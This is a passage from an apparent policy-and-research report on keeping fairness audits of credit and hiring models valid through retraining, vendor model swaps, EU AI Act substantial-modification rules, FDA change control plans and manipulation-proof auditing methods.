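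Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, and found that OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice their documents stated. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Even six months' notice would have been shorter than the year for which New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit.

The notice periods are also weaker than they look, because they appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. Anthropic's 60-day period, for example, is not in its commercial terms. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and all of them let the company change or discontinue the service. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private contracts, which Facchini did not see.

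A provider can also change what customers receive without withdrawing a model. On 8 October 2026 Google announced in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still works and nothing in the answers shows the switch, so a customer who doesn't read the changelog would have to detect it by testing. Smaller changes may have no date. OpenAI says it alters its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the output of an unchanged model, but its documents don't record such a change between Facchini's two tests of GPT-4.1. One author classified all the passages, with help from a language model, so the review lacks the usual check by a second reader. However, most of the argument depends on the dates and notice periods, which are easy to verify.

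### Updates to a model that the organisation controls

The lender does not depend on a provider's notices, but it still needs to know how retraining affects the gap between groups. The longest record comes from medicine. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used 1.74 million operations on US military veterans to study three models that predicted death, hospital readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on 2013 data and followed them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. One copy of each model stayed fixed, while software monitored the other copy and adjusted it whenever its predicted risks moved too far from the actual rates. The software adjusted the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

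The difference in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes in the fixed copies, so leaving a model unchanged did not keep the audited property constant. The adjustments returned the gap to roughly its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy gap between Black and white patients also grew over the years, and the adjustments improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

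Without adjustment, the pneumonia model's risk estimates got worse for men and stayed about as good for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Adjusting the model helped men more than women and restored the gap. Men made up 91% of the patients, so a procedure that seeks the best overall fit will mostly fit men. A lender that retrains for overall accuracy could have the same problem with any small group of applicants.

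The study is exploratory, and its many comparisons will have produced some false alarms. Its updates were also mild, because the software only corrected how the models' scores translated into risks. The lender refits its whole model every month, so the gap between groups could grow or shrink by more than in the study.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

Retraining can change decisions about individuals even if every group's figures stay the same. The training data and the goal of accuracy usually leave many different models that satisfy the developer's tests equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Small accidents, such as the random numbers that start the training or a few replaced records, determine which model the developer gets. Leo Breiman had described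 the same effect in 2001 and named it after *Rashomon*, a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example that works equally well for loans. Suppose 100 applicants answer two yes-or-no questions, with 25 people giving each of the four possible pairs of answers. The 50 people who answer yes to exactly one question will repay, and the rest will not. A simple scoring rule, which adds points for each answer and approves everyone above a threshold, can get at most 75 people right. Four different rules achieve this, and each is wrong about a different 25 people. So any two of the rules disagree about 50 applicants, and every applicant's result depends on which rule the lender uses.

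When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right, so the share of people on whom they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong for 10% of applicants could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them, so accuracy alone is not enough to determine how often they disagree.

Marx and colleagues proposed two measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if a developer replaced the chosen model with a single competitor of similar accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one such competitor. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, they found a model that was 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for more than 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people. These are worst cases, because the researchers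 searched for the models that disagreed most, which a lender retraining on schedule does not do.

In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) approximated ordinary retraining by training neural networks on part of a dataset and then on all of it. They measured churn, the share of predictions that differ before and after an update. An update that added 5% of the records changed 2.9% of predictions in credit data and 0.7% in mortgage data. One that added half the records changed 5.0% and 4.2%. Overall performance hardly changed. Churn also depended on the type of model. In a network designed to estimate its own uncertainty, the larger update changed 6.7% of predictions in the credit data and 12% in the mortgage data.

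A more reassuring result comes from Catalonia, whose prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate alternatives to it and applied them to the people released in 2019. The models used quite different weights, but all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, so swapping one model for another would change the prediction for about one person in eleven. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo think their requirements helped produce this agreement, since every model had to treat groups similarly and could never raise someone's risk for making progress in prison.

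### Six hundred applicants

Suppose the lender retrains its model, and the new version has the same accuracy and approval rates as January's but gives a different decision for 6% of applicants in each group. In a month with 10,000 applications, the change of version would alter the decision for 600 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved by the old version | 2,000 | 1,750 |
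| Approved before, now refused | 150 | 150 |
| Refused before, now approved | 150 | 150 |
| Approved by the new version | 2,000 | 1,750 |

The changes cancel out within each group, so the impact ratio is still 0.875 and the audit report is still correct. Accuracy doesn't reveal the changes either, because each version is right about 300 of the 600 people. The lender cannot easily find out which 300, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

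A rate of 6% is high for one monthly update. The lender replaces one month of records out of 36, or about 3% of its data, which is similar to the smaller update that Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested. At the rates they found for standard networks, between 70 and 290 decisions would change each month. Larger changes to the data or a less stable type of model could change 600 or more.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that a refused applicant may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. One could reply that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that an applicant near it had no right to either answer. That reply is reasonable when someone narrowly misses a fixed threshold, but weaker when the lender attributed the refusal to a particular weakness that an equally good model would have ignored.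 A regulator concerned with group B's treatment can rely on the unchanged ratio, but the ratio does not justify an individual refusal to the applicant. If the lender kept the old version, it could count the changed decisions by running both versions on the same applications.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the competing models produces. In their test, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks from 43% under a typical single model to about 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend this trade-off by arguing that doubt in criminal justice should favour the person judged. The argument does not carry over directly to lending, because a lender that approved everyone whom any good model would approve would make more bad loans, which also harm the borrowers who cannot repay them.

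### When people review the output

Cases where equally accurate models disagree are natural candidates for human review. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers of systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act search for equally accurate models and show deployers where the predictions conflict. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) found in experiments for *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that combining several equally accurate models let far fewer wrong predictions escape review than relying on one, and only moderately increased the number of cases sent to people. They caution that the models can all agree on a wrong prediction.

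Reviewers get used to a particular version, so an update can make their decisions worse. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, had people make 150 decisions with advice from a classifier that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85% of the time. People and the classifier together did better after the update if the new classifier made no new kinds of error, but worse if it did, even though its advice was more accurate on average.

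People who work with a model learn when to trust it. Suppose a loan officer knows which 20 cases in 100 the old model gets wrong and corrects all of them, so the final decisions contain no errors. The new model gets only 15 cases wrong, but 10 of those are of a kind that the old model always got right. Until the officer notices, those 10 mistakes reach the final decisions. The team's performance in the experiment stabilised after the disruption, but a lender that retrains every month may give its officers little time to adjust.

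Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for mistakes that the old one did not make, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to ease this trade-off by tailoring the update to each user, but the gains varied widely between users. The penalty also makes the new version more likely to repeat the old one's correct decisions, so if the old version was correct more often for some groups than for others, that disparity may persist.

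Later field evidence suggests that experienced reviewers may not follow a changed score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a randomised experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models in the same way, one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two. The models performed similarly overall but put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random for each applicant. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

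The margin of error on that result extends to an increase of about 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the experiment cannot exclude a rise of roughly a quarter in an applicant's chances. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. A loan officer with thirty seconds per file has less information to weigh against the model's score. The officers also did not experience the kind of update that Bansal and colleagues tested. They saw scores from both models all season without knowing which was which, so they had no chance to learn one model's weaknesses and then have that knowledge go out of date.

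Other research that Lee and colleagues review is mixed. Staff who screened child welfare calls were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, though they used the scores less over time. An auditor therefore can't assume that human review will cancel out the effect of a new version on final decisions, or that it will leave that effect unchanged. The lender's auditor could compare how often officers overturn the model before and after each retraining, separately for groups A and B. If officers have learned to correct the old version's mistakes mainly for one group, and an update makes that knowledge useless, the gap in final approvals can change even when the gap in the model's recommendations doesn't.

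## When a retrained system needs a new audit

A regulator could require the lender to commission an audit after every retraining. The lender would then pay for twelve audits a year, mostly of versions that differ little from the previous one. If the regulator required a new audit only after important changes, somebody would have to decide which changes count as important, preferably before the lender makes them. The European Union has tried to define such changes in law, and American regulators of medical devices let companies describe them in advance.

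### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring for loans and CV-sorting software, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The lender counts as the provider because it builds its model for its own use.

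Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same organisation continues to use the system.

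For a credit model, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as credit and hiring, and the official text of the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex provides for outside assessment bodies only for the biometric systems on that list. The lender could therefore make a substantial modification, reassess the system and pass it without any independent auditor seeing the results. The definition of a substantial modification still matters for audits, because any law that required independent audits would need a similar rule about which changes require a new one.

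The definition is difficult to apply to retraining because the lender usually has to test a new version to find out whether it still complies, which means doing part of the assessment to learn whether one is needed. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, sets a lower threshold. Any change that "may affect" compliance is enough, such as a new operating system. Almost any unplanned retraining would meet that threshold. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but the recital cannot override it.

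The Act also sets no numerical limit on the gap between groups. Providers must examine their data for possible bias and declare how accurate their systems are, but a fall in the impact ratio from 0.875 to 0.79 does not by itself show that the lender's model has stopped complying. A regulator could show noncompliance more easily if the lender's own assessment had promised a minimum ratio. Technical standards may eventually supply more exact tests, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

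The idea of substantial modification comes from EU product safety law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, condenses the older rules into a rule of thumb. A change is substantial if it requires extra safeguards because it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, introduces a new danger or makes an existing one worse. Under the older rules, manufacturers also don't have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect. This exemption would help the lender less than it might help a lift manufacturer, because retraining can alter any of the model's scores. The lender could skip tests of its security arrangements, which retraining does not affect, but would have to repeat every test of performance and bias.

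### Changes that the provider plans in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits a model that adjusts itself after every repayment better than it fits the lender's model, which staff retrain separately and then release. But the lender can also rely on the general definition of a substantial change, which excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned.

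CERRE reads the exception strictly, so that changes in performance must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. This is more convincing than a reading under which foreseeing the retraining is enough, because that would let a provider avoid reassessment simply by predicting that its system would change. Suppose the lender wrote in its January assessment only that staff will retrain the model every month. It would have foreseen the retraining but not the lower approval rate for group B. To meet the stricter test, the lender's plan would need to state which records it will use, which tests each version must pass, and what happens to a version that fails.

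Providers also have to choose how much to put in the plan. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, since a broad initial assessment costs more but leaves fewer changes to reassess later. Regulators should therefore expect broad plans, and should check whether providers tested the whole range of changes they claim to have foreseen.

Under a separate rule on feedback loops in Article 15(4), developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The lender faces this risk because it learns about repayment only from people whose loans it approved. In January it approves 20% of the 2,500 group B applicants with short credit histories, so it will have 500 repayment records from them. If a later version approves only 10% of the same number, the lender will have 250 records, and so less evidence that could show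 its refusals were mistaken. The lender could approve a small random selection of people just below the threshold and record whether they repay, although it would lose money on some of those loans.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lives and to evaluate whether they still comply. This duty applies even if nobody has changed the software, so it covers drift, which the definition of substantial modification leaves out. The Act's logging duties should provide some of the data. The Commission could originally prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 amendments removed that power, partly to give providers more flexibility, and instead require the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Two lenders could therefore monitor different properties and both claim to have complied, and a regulator would find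 it hard to compare their results.

### Start dates and systems already in use

The high-risk requirements do not yet bind the lender. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit and employment. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later.

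A system already in use when the requirements start is exempt until its design undergoes "significant changes", according to *Article 111* as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in June that the exemption still used the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, but the final text moved that date too, so systems launched during the sixteen-month delay can also qualify.

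Whether the requirements ever apply to the lender can therefore depend on whether retraining is a significant change. Suppose the lender puts its model into use in November 2027 and then refits the same type of model to the same input variables every month. If a refit leaves the design unchanged, the lender could continue for years without a conformity assessment, even though none of the original model's fitted weights remain.

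Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases the test as whether somebody has "substantially modified" the system, and a recital in the original Act treats the test and substantial modification as equivalent in substance. But the definition of substantial modification is hard to apply to an exempt system. It refers to a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment, and an exempt system never had one. Read literally, this makes every change to the lender's model unforeseen. A regulator would then have to decide whether the change affected compliance with requirements that the model had never had to meet.

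The European Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, an announcement from December 2025, listed them among those planned for 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026, covers only whether a system is high-risk. Businesses had until 23 July to comment on it, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). In August, *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, listed four published guidelines, none of them on substantial modification. Such guidelines are not binding anyway, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

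### A hiring tool and a hospital

CERRE tests the definition on an invented retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the clearest case, the retailer starts using the tool to consider existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and take on a provider's duties.

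CERRE then describes smaller changes and leaves their status open. In one, the retailer retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance across demographic groups shifts slightly. The lender is in the same situation. On the stricter reading of the exception, the result depends on whether the original assessment set limits on such shifts and whether the new version stays within them. A provider that set no limits cannot show that it foresaw the shift.

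In another variant, the retailer uses the vendor's controls to change how much weight the tool gives to different qualifications and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Neither the code nor the training data changes. Suppose the lower cut-off raises the share of group A on the shortlist from 40% to 50%, and that of group B from 35% to 38%. The impact ratio falls from 0.875 to 0.76, even though more people from both groups reach the shortlist. The vendor clearly foresaw that customers would use the controls, but it may not have tested every combination of settings. A new assessment seems justified for any combination outside the range it tested.

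The vendor might also replace the general-purpose language model the tool runs on. CERRE supposes that the new model significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Bias could also change a lot, since switching to DeepSeek's successor model in Facchini's experiment turned a pass on the four-fifths benchmark into a clear failure. A vendor can foresee replacing the model, but it cannot assess one that does not exist yet. It can only commit in advance to a test and a passing score. If the plan contains neither, it seems right to treat the replacement as a substantial modification.

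A retailer might instead extend the tool to all its vacancies without retraining or otherwise changing it. The tool would then rank applicants for manager jobs against a profile written for shop assistants. CERRE finds the law clearer when a system moves from one listed use to another than when its purpose expands within a single listed use, as it does here. Since the original assessment specified entry-level jobs, there is a good argument that the purpose has changed.

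The hospital example shows a different weakness, because each system passes its own test. One vendor's software estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and the hospital sends that estimate to other vendors' systems. One recommends anaesthetic doses. Another monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse, using a more sensitive setting for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor then recalibrates its risk score on more recent patients, which makes the score more accurate for elderly people. An approved change plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

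Suppose the old score overstated the risk for many elderly patients. They used to get the sensitive alarm setting, and now they get the ordinary one. The alarm's vendor chose both settings by testing them with the old scores, so some elderly patients may now deteriorate further before the alarm sounds. Nobody has changed the alarm itself, so on a literal reading it has not been modified.

Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring monitoring to cover, where relevant, a system's interaction with other AI systems. But the alarm's vendor can investigate only if it learns about the new score, and CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of changes. The hospital, the only organisation in contact with all the vendors, could require each of them to announce updates and could test the whole chain before accepting one.

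Trials of new versions are also hard to classify. A provider may send a random selection of real users to an updated version and compare the results with those of the current one. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that such a trial could therefore count either as development or as use of a modified system. If the lender included 500 applicants in such a trial, the refusals would take effect under either classification.

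CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, as EU authorities have done for medical software, and to exempt routine updates from the rule as far as possible. Otherwise, it argues, companies may postpone improvements to avoid a new assessment. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, and large providers would benefit from a narrow rule. However, the paper also proposes a safeguard that would burden them: a periodic check on whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification.

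### Predetermined change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, including software, has more experience with planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so frequent retraining could require repeated applications. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

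The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI software, first issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the modifications, which lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against stated criteria and release it;
- an impact assessment, which compares the modified device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers the combined effect of all of them.

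The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If the manufacturer wants to make a change the plan does not cover, it generally has to follow the ordinary procedure.

In February 2020, before the statute was passed, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that shows medical staff without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. Its maker, Caption Health, had included a change plan in the application, and the FDA drew attention to that plan in its 2021 action plan for AI software. Experts can quickly judge whether a new version of such software produces good images. The lender can calculate a new version's approval rates just as quickly, but has to wait months or years to see whether the borrowers repay. A change plan for lending would need to state what the lender does with a new version in the meantime.

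With those adjustments, the lender could write a similar plan describing the monthly refit, which uses the same inputs and the latest 36 months of records. The protocol would require each version to reach an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on the most recent month's applicants, because April's version would have passed a test on January's applicants. A test on March's applicants would have given a result closer to April's, but would not have guaranteed April's result.

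The American and European approaches differ mainly in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, so it can reject vague descriptions or lenient tests. Under the AI Act, the lender would judge whether its own plan is adequate. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, might disagree later, but by then the lender could have used many versions of its system under the plan.

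### Gradual decline through approved updates

Even a plan that an outsider has approved can let a system slowly get worse. Drug researchers call a similar problem bio-creep. In a non-inferiority trial, they test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a small margin. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, drugs can get steadily worse even though every trial succeeds. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon applied this idea to software updates in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021).

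Suppose the lender's model is correct on 90% of loans, and the release test allows each version to be one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor. After twelve updates, accuracy could have fallen to 78% even though every version passed the test.

Some tolerance for a drop in accuracy is hard to avoid. If the lender tests two versions on 2,500 past loans and they disagree about 6% of them, it can measure the difference in accuracy only to within about one percentage point either way. If it required proof that accuracy had not fallen at all, it would reject many harmless updates.

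The same thing can happen to the impact ratio. Suppose the plan allows the ratio to fall by up to 0.03 in one month, and the ratio fell steadily between January and April.

| Month | Impact ratio | Fall since previous month | Fall since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.875 | – | – |
| February | 0.845 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| March | 0.815 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| April | 0.786 | 0.029 | 0.089 |

All three updates pass when the lender compares each month with the one before. If it compares each month with January instead, March fails while the ratio is still above four-fifths.

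Accuracy would fall to 78% only if every update did harm, which a competent lender would not expect. But accuracy can still decline under a competent lender. If each update is equally likely to raise or lower accuracy by one point, about one lender in five will finish the year at 86% or below. In simulations, Feng, Emerson and Simon found that models regularly deteriorated when the approval rules did not control how often bad updates got through. Rules that did control this limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates. However, the researchers assumed that the population and the source of data stayed the same, whereas the lender's applicants changed between January and April.

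The simplest protection is for the lender to compare every new version with a fixed baseline, the January version. If the tolerance is one point, any version that passes should be at least 89% accurate, apart from measurement error. American law contains a similar safeguard. Many manufacturers get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the existing device has a change plan, the 2022 statute requires manufacturers to compare theirs with the version the FDA authorised, without the later changes. The AI Act's definition could work in the same way, since it refers to the initial conformity assessment. If regulators measured each change against that assessment rather than the previous version's results, small declines would add up and eventually count as substantial.

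To use a fixed baseline, the lender must keep January's version in working order so that it can run both versions on the same recent cases. Keeping only January's accuracy score would take less effort, but it can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a recession makes repayment harder to predict. On recent loans, January's version is right 84% of the time, the current version 85% and a new candidate 87%. A rule based on the old score might require 89%, which would block the candidate and leave the lender with a less accurate model. The candidate would pass if the lender compared it with January's version on the same loans.

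Comparing a new version only with January's would let through one that was right just 83% of the time, which may be too inaccurate for anyone to use. The lender therefore needs to use that comparison to decide whether a new version may replace the current model, and a separate minimum accuracy to decide whether to use a model at all.

A fixed baseline also doesn't preserve improvements. If the model rises to 94% by June, later versions can fall back to 89% and still pass. The lender could raise the baseline whenever a version does better, but the highest score in a series of tests is usually partly luck, so a baseline of 94% could cause the lender to reject later versions that are just as good.

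CERRE's periodic check on accumulated updates would also catch bio-creep, but more slowly. If the check were yearly, accuracy could fall by up to twelve points before anyone noticed. Comparing every release with the baseline would reveal the problem at the second such update and add little work, since the lender already tests each version.

### Calendar, change and outcome triggers

The timing of a new audit can depend on the date, on changes the organisation makes to its system, or on outcomes for the people the system decides about. The lender's January audits and the annual audits in New York City's law on hiring software follow a calendar. A change trigger requires a new audit when the organisation modifies its system in a specified way, as with substantial modification under the AI Act. An outcome trigger requires one when a measured result crosses a limit, for example when the impact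 ratio in any month falls below 0.8.

| What happens | Audit every January | Audit after a substantial modification | Audit when a month's ratio is below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining lowers the ratio to 0.79 in April | Next January | Only if the plan does not cover the change | Early May |
| The applicants change but the software does not | Next January | No audit | After the first month below 0.8 |
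| A supplier replaces the model without notice | Next January | No audit, unless the lender finds out | Only if the ratio falls below 0.8 |
| Retraining changes 600 decisions but not the ratio | Next January | Only if the plan does not cover the change | No audit |

A fixed schedule is the easiest trigger to enforce, because a regulator only has to check the date on the report. It also lets the lender and its auditor plan their work. But the interval doesn't depend on how quickly the system changes. A year may be too long for a model that the lender refits every month and unnecessarily short for an open-weight model that runs on the same tests with the same settings.

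Of the three triggers, only a change trigger is designed to start an audit before the new version affects anybody. It depends on the organisation knowing about the change and classifying it honestly. A lender that wants to avoid an audit could split a large change into several small ones or describe a new model as routine maintenance. If the trigger is too sensitive, the lender may keep using an outdated model to avoid the expense of an audit. Similarly, Upstart gave up its no-action letter when the bureau wanted time to study a planned change.

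An outcome trigger can catch a change without anyone knowing its cause, whether that is retraining, drift or a supplier's unannounced replacement of the system, provided the change affects the chosen measure. But it catches the change only after applicants have been affected. By the time the lender calculates April's ratio, it has already refused 3,350 applicants from group B that month. The trigger also depends on results the lender can measure promptly, so it suits approval rates better than wrongful refusals, which the lender cannot observe.

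An organisation can also avoid an audit by raising its monthly figure without fixing the system. April fell only 30 approvals short of the benchmark, so a lender that watched its running total could make up the difference in the last days of the month. An auditor who received daily figures might notice the late rise in approvals. Regulators could discourage this by setting the limit on a three-month average as well as on each month, although a sudden fall takes longer to show up in an average.

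Because these triggers have different weaknesses, combining them would work better than relying on any one. The lender could calculate its ratio every month and commission an audit whenever it falls below 0.8. It could also have an outsider assess, before release, any change that its plan does not cover, such as a new type of model or data source. In the example, April's figures would lead to an audit in May, eight months before the one scheduled for January. The January audit would still be necessary, but the auditor would use it to check that the lender had followed its plan, compared each version with the right baseline and calculated the monthly ratios correctly. If the lender had left some refused applicants out of its April figures, for instance, neither of the other triggers would have started an audit.

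## Linking an audit to the versions that run afterwards

Even a lender that commissions a new audit whenever its monthly ratio falls below 0.8 will use most of its versions before any outsider has tested them. Computer scientists have looked for ways to make an audit done in January informative about the version running in April. An auditor can limit which versions the lender may switch to, obtain proof of which version made a decision, or compare samples of outputs to detect a switch.

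### Holding a company to its recorded answers

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that passes an audit and then changes its model. The auditor submits test applications and records the model's answers. The company may later switch to any model that gives the same answers to those applications, and the set of such models is called the version space. An audit is manipulation-proof if every model in the version space has nearly the same gap between groups, so that the auditor's estimate of the gap stays accurate whichever model the company chooses.

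A random sample doesn't guarantee this. Suppose group B has 200 possible applicants, the auditor submits 100 of them at random, and the company's type of model can produce any combination of answers. The company can later approve or refuse the other 100 as it likes, so the group's approval rate could fall anywhere in a 50-percentage-point range. The sample may have measured January's rate accurately, but it does little to restrict April's.

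Well-chosen questions do better when the model is simple. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off, and there are 1,000 possible incomes. The auditor tests the middle income, then the middle of whichever half still contains the cut-off, and so on, finding the cut-off in at most ten questions. All the models left in the version space then make the same decision about any given applicant.

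But the lender can no longer move its cut-off at all. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) makes this objection in general terms. The number of questions grows with the number needed to reconstruct the model, so a company that must repeat all its answers is left with practically the same model. Yan and Zhang's best procedure leaves some freedom in principle, since it stops once the remaining models have similar gaps, but it takes too much computation to use on realistic models. The lender would have trouble with either that procedure or their faster, randomised one, because if a monthly refit changes 1% of decisions and the auditor has recorded 500 answers, the chance that all 500 stay the same is below 1%.

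The method has the opposite weakness for flexible models, because the recorded answers restrict the company too little. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. In *Fairness Auditing* (2026), Verma, Manisha and Gujar calculated that such a company could then widen the gap by at least (N − B) / s. Here N is the number of people whose decisions the company would have to reverse to make the gap as wide as possible, B is the number of recorded answers, and s is the size of the larger group.

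For the lender in January, N is 4,750, the sum of the 3,000 refused applicants in group A and the 1,750 approved applicants in group B. If the auditor records 1,000 answers, the gap could rise by (4,750 − 1,000) / 5,000, or 75 percentage points, however well the auditor chooses them. To keep the rise to five points, the auditor would have to record 4,500 answers. The auditor also wants the recorded answers to estimate January's gap accurately. If they must include 500 people from each group and match the true gap to within one point, the possible rise increases to 84 points, because the auditor can't concentrate on the decisions most worth protecting.

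These are worst cases, since a lender has no obvious reason to want the widest possible gap. When Verma, Manisha and Gujar tested logistic regression models and neural networks on data about students, loans and reoffending, the gap moved less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the movement but did not eliminate it.

### Permitted models and the prospect class

In Ajarra and Basu's approach, the company gives the auditor a "strategic class", the set of models it is considering, before it updates. The audited model need not belong to this class, so a lender could replace a simple scoring formula with a neural network. The auditor then looks for the "prospect class", the models in the strategic class that keep the audited property within a set tolerance. This resembles a change plan approved in advance, except that the auditor approves particular models instead of a procedure for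 producing them.

Suppose the lender is considering four models, with gaps of 4.5, 5.8, 7 and 9 percentage points on the auditor's data. January's gap was 5 points and the tolerance is one point, so the first two models belong to the prospect class. A model with no gap would not belong, because the definition excludes any model whose gap differs from January's by more than one point, even if the gap is smaller. A regulator would probably prefer an upper limit on the gap.

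Ajarra and Basu define two levels of auditability. A strategic class is weakly auditable if an auditor with enough labelled cases can, with high probability, find one model in it whose gap is about as close to the audited model's as the class allows. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can identify exactly which models in it are acceptable. Weak auditing would give the lender one model it could adopt, while strong auditing would let it choose from all the acceptable models.

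The number of cases an auditor needs depends on how varied the models in the class are. The usual measure of variety is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases to which the models can give every combination of yes and no. For straight-line rules on a graph it is three, since a line can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four. An auditor measuring the gap in approval rates between groups needs less detail, because different combinations can produce the same gap. If two of the three points are women and the third is a man, approving only the first woman creates the same gap as approving only the second. Ajarra and Basu's formula reduces the eight combinations to five. Their "SP dimension", named after statistical parity (equal approval rates), is the base-two logarithm of that number, here about 2.3.

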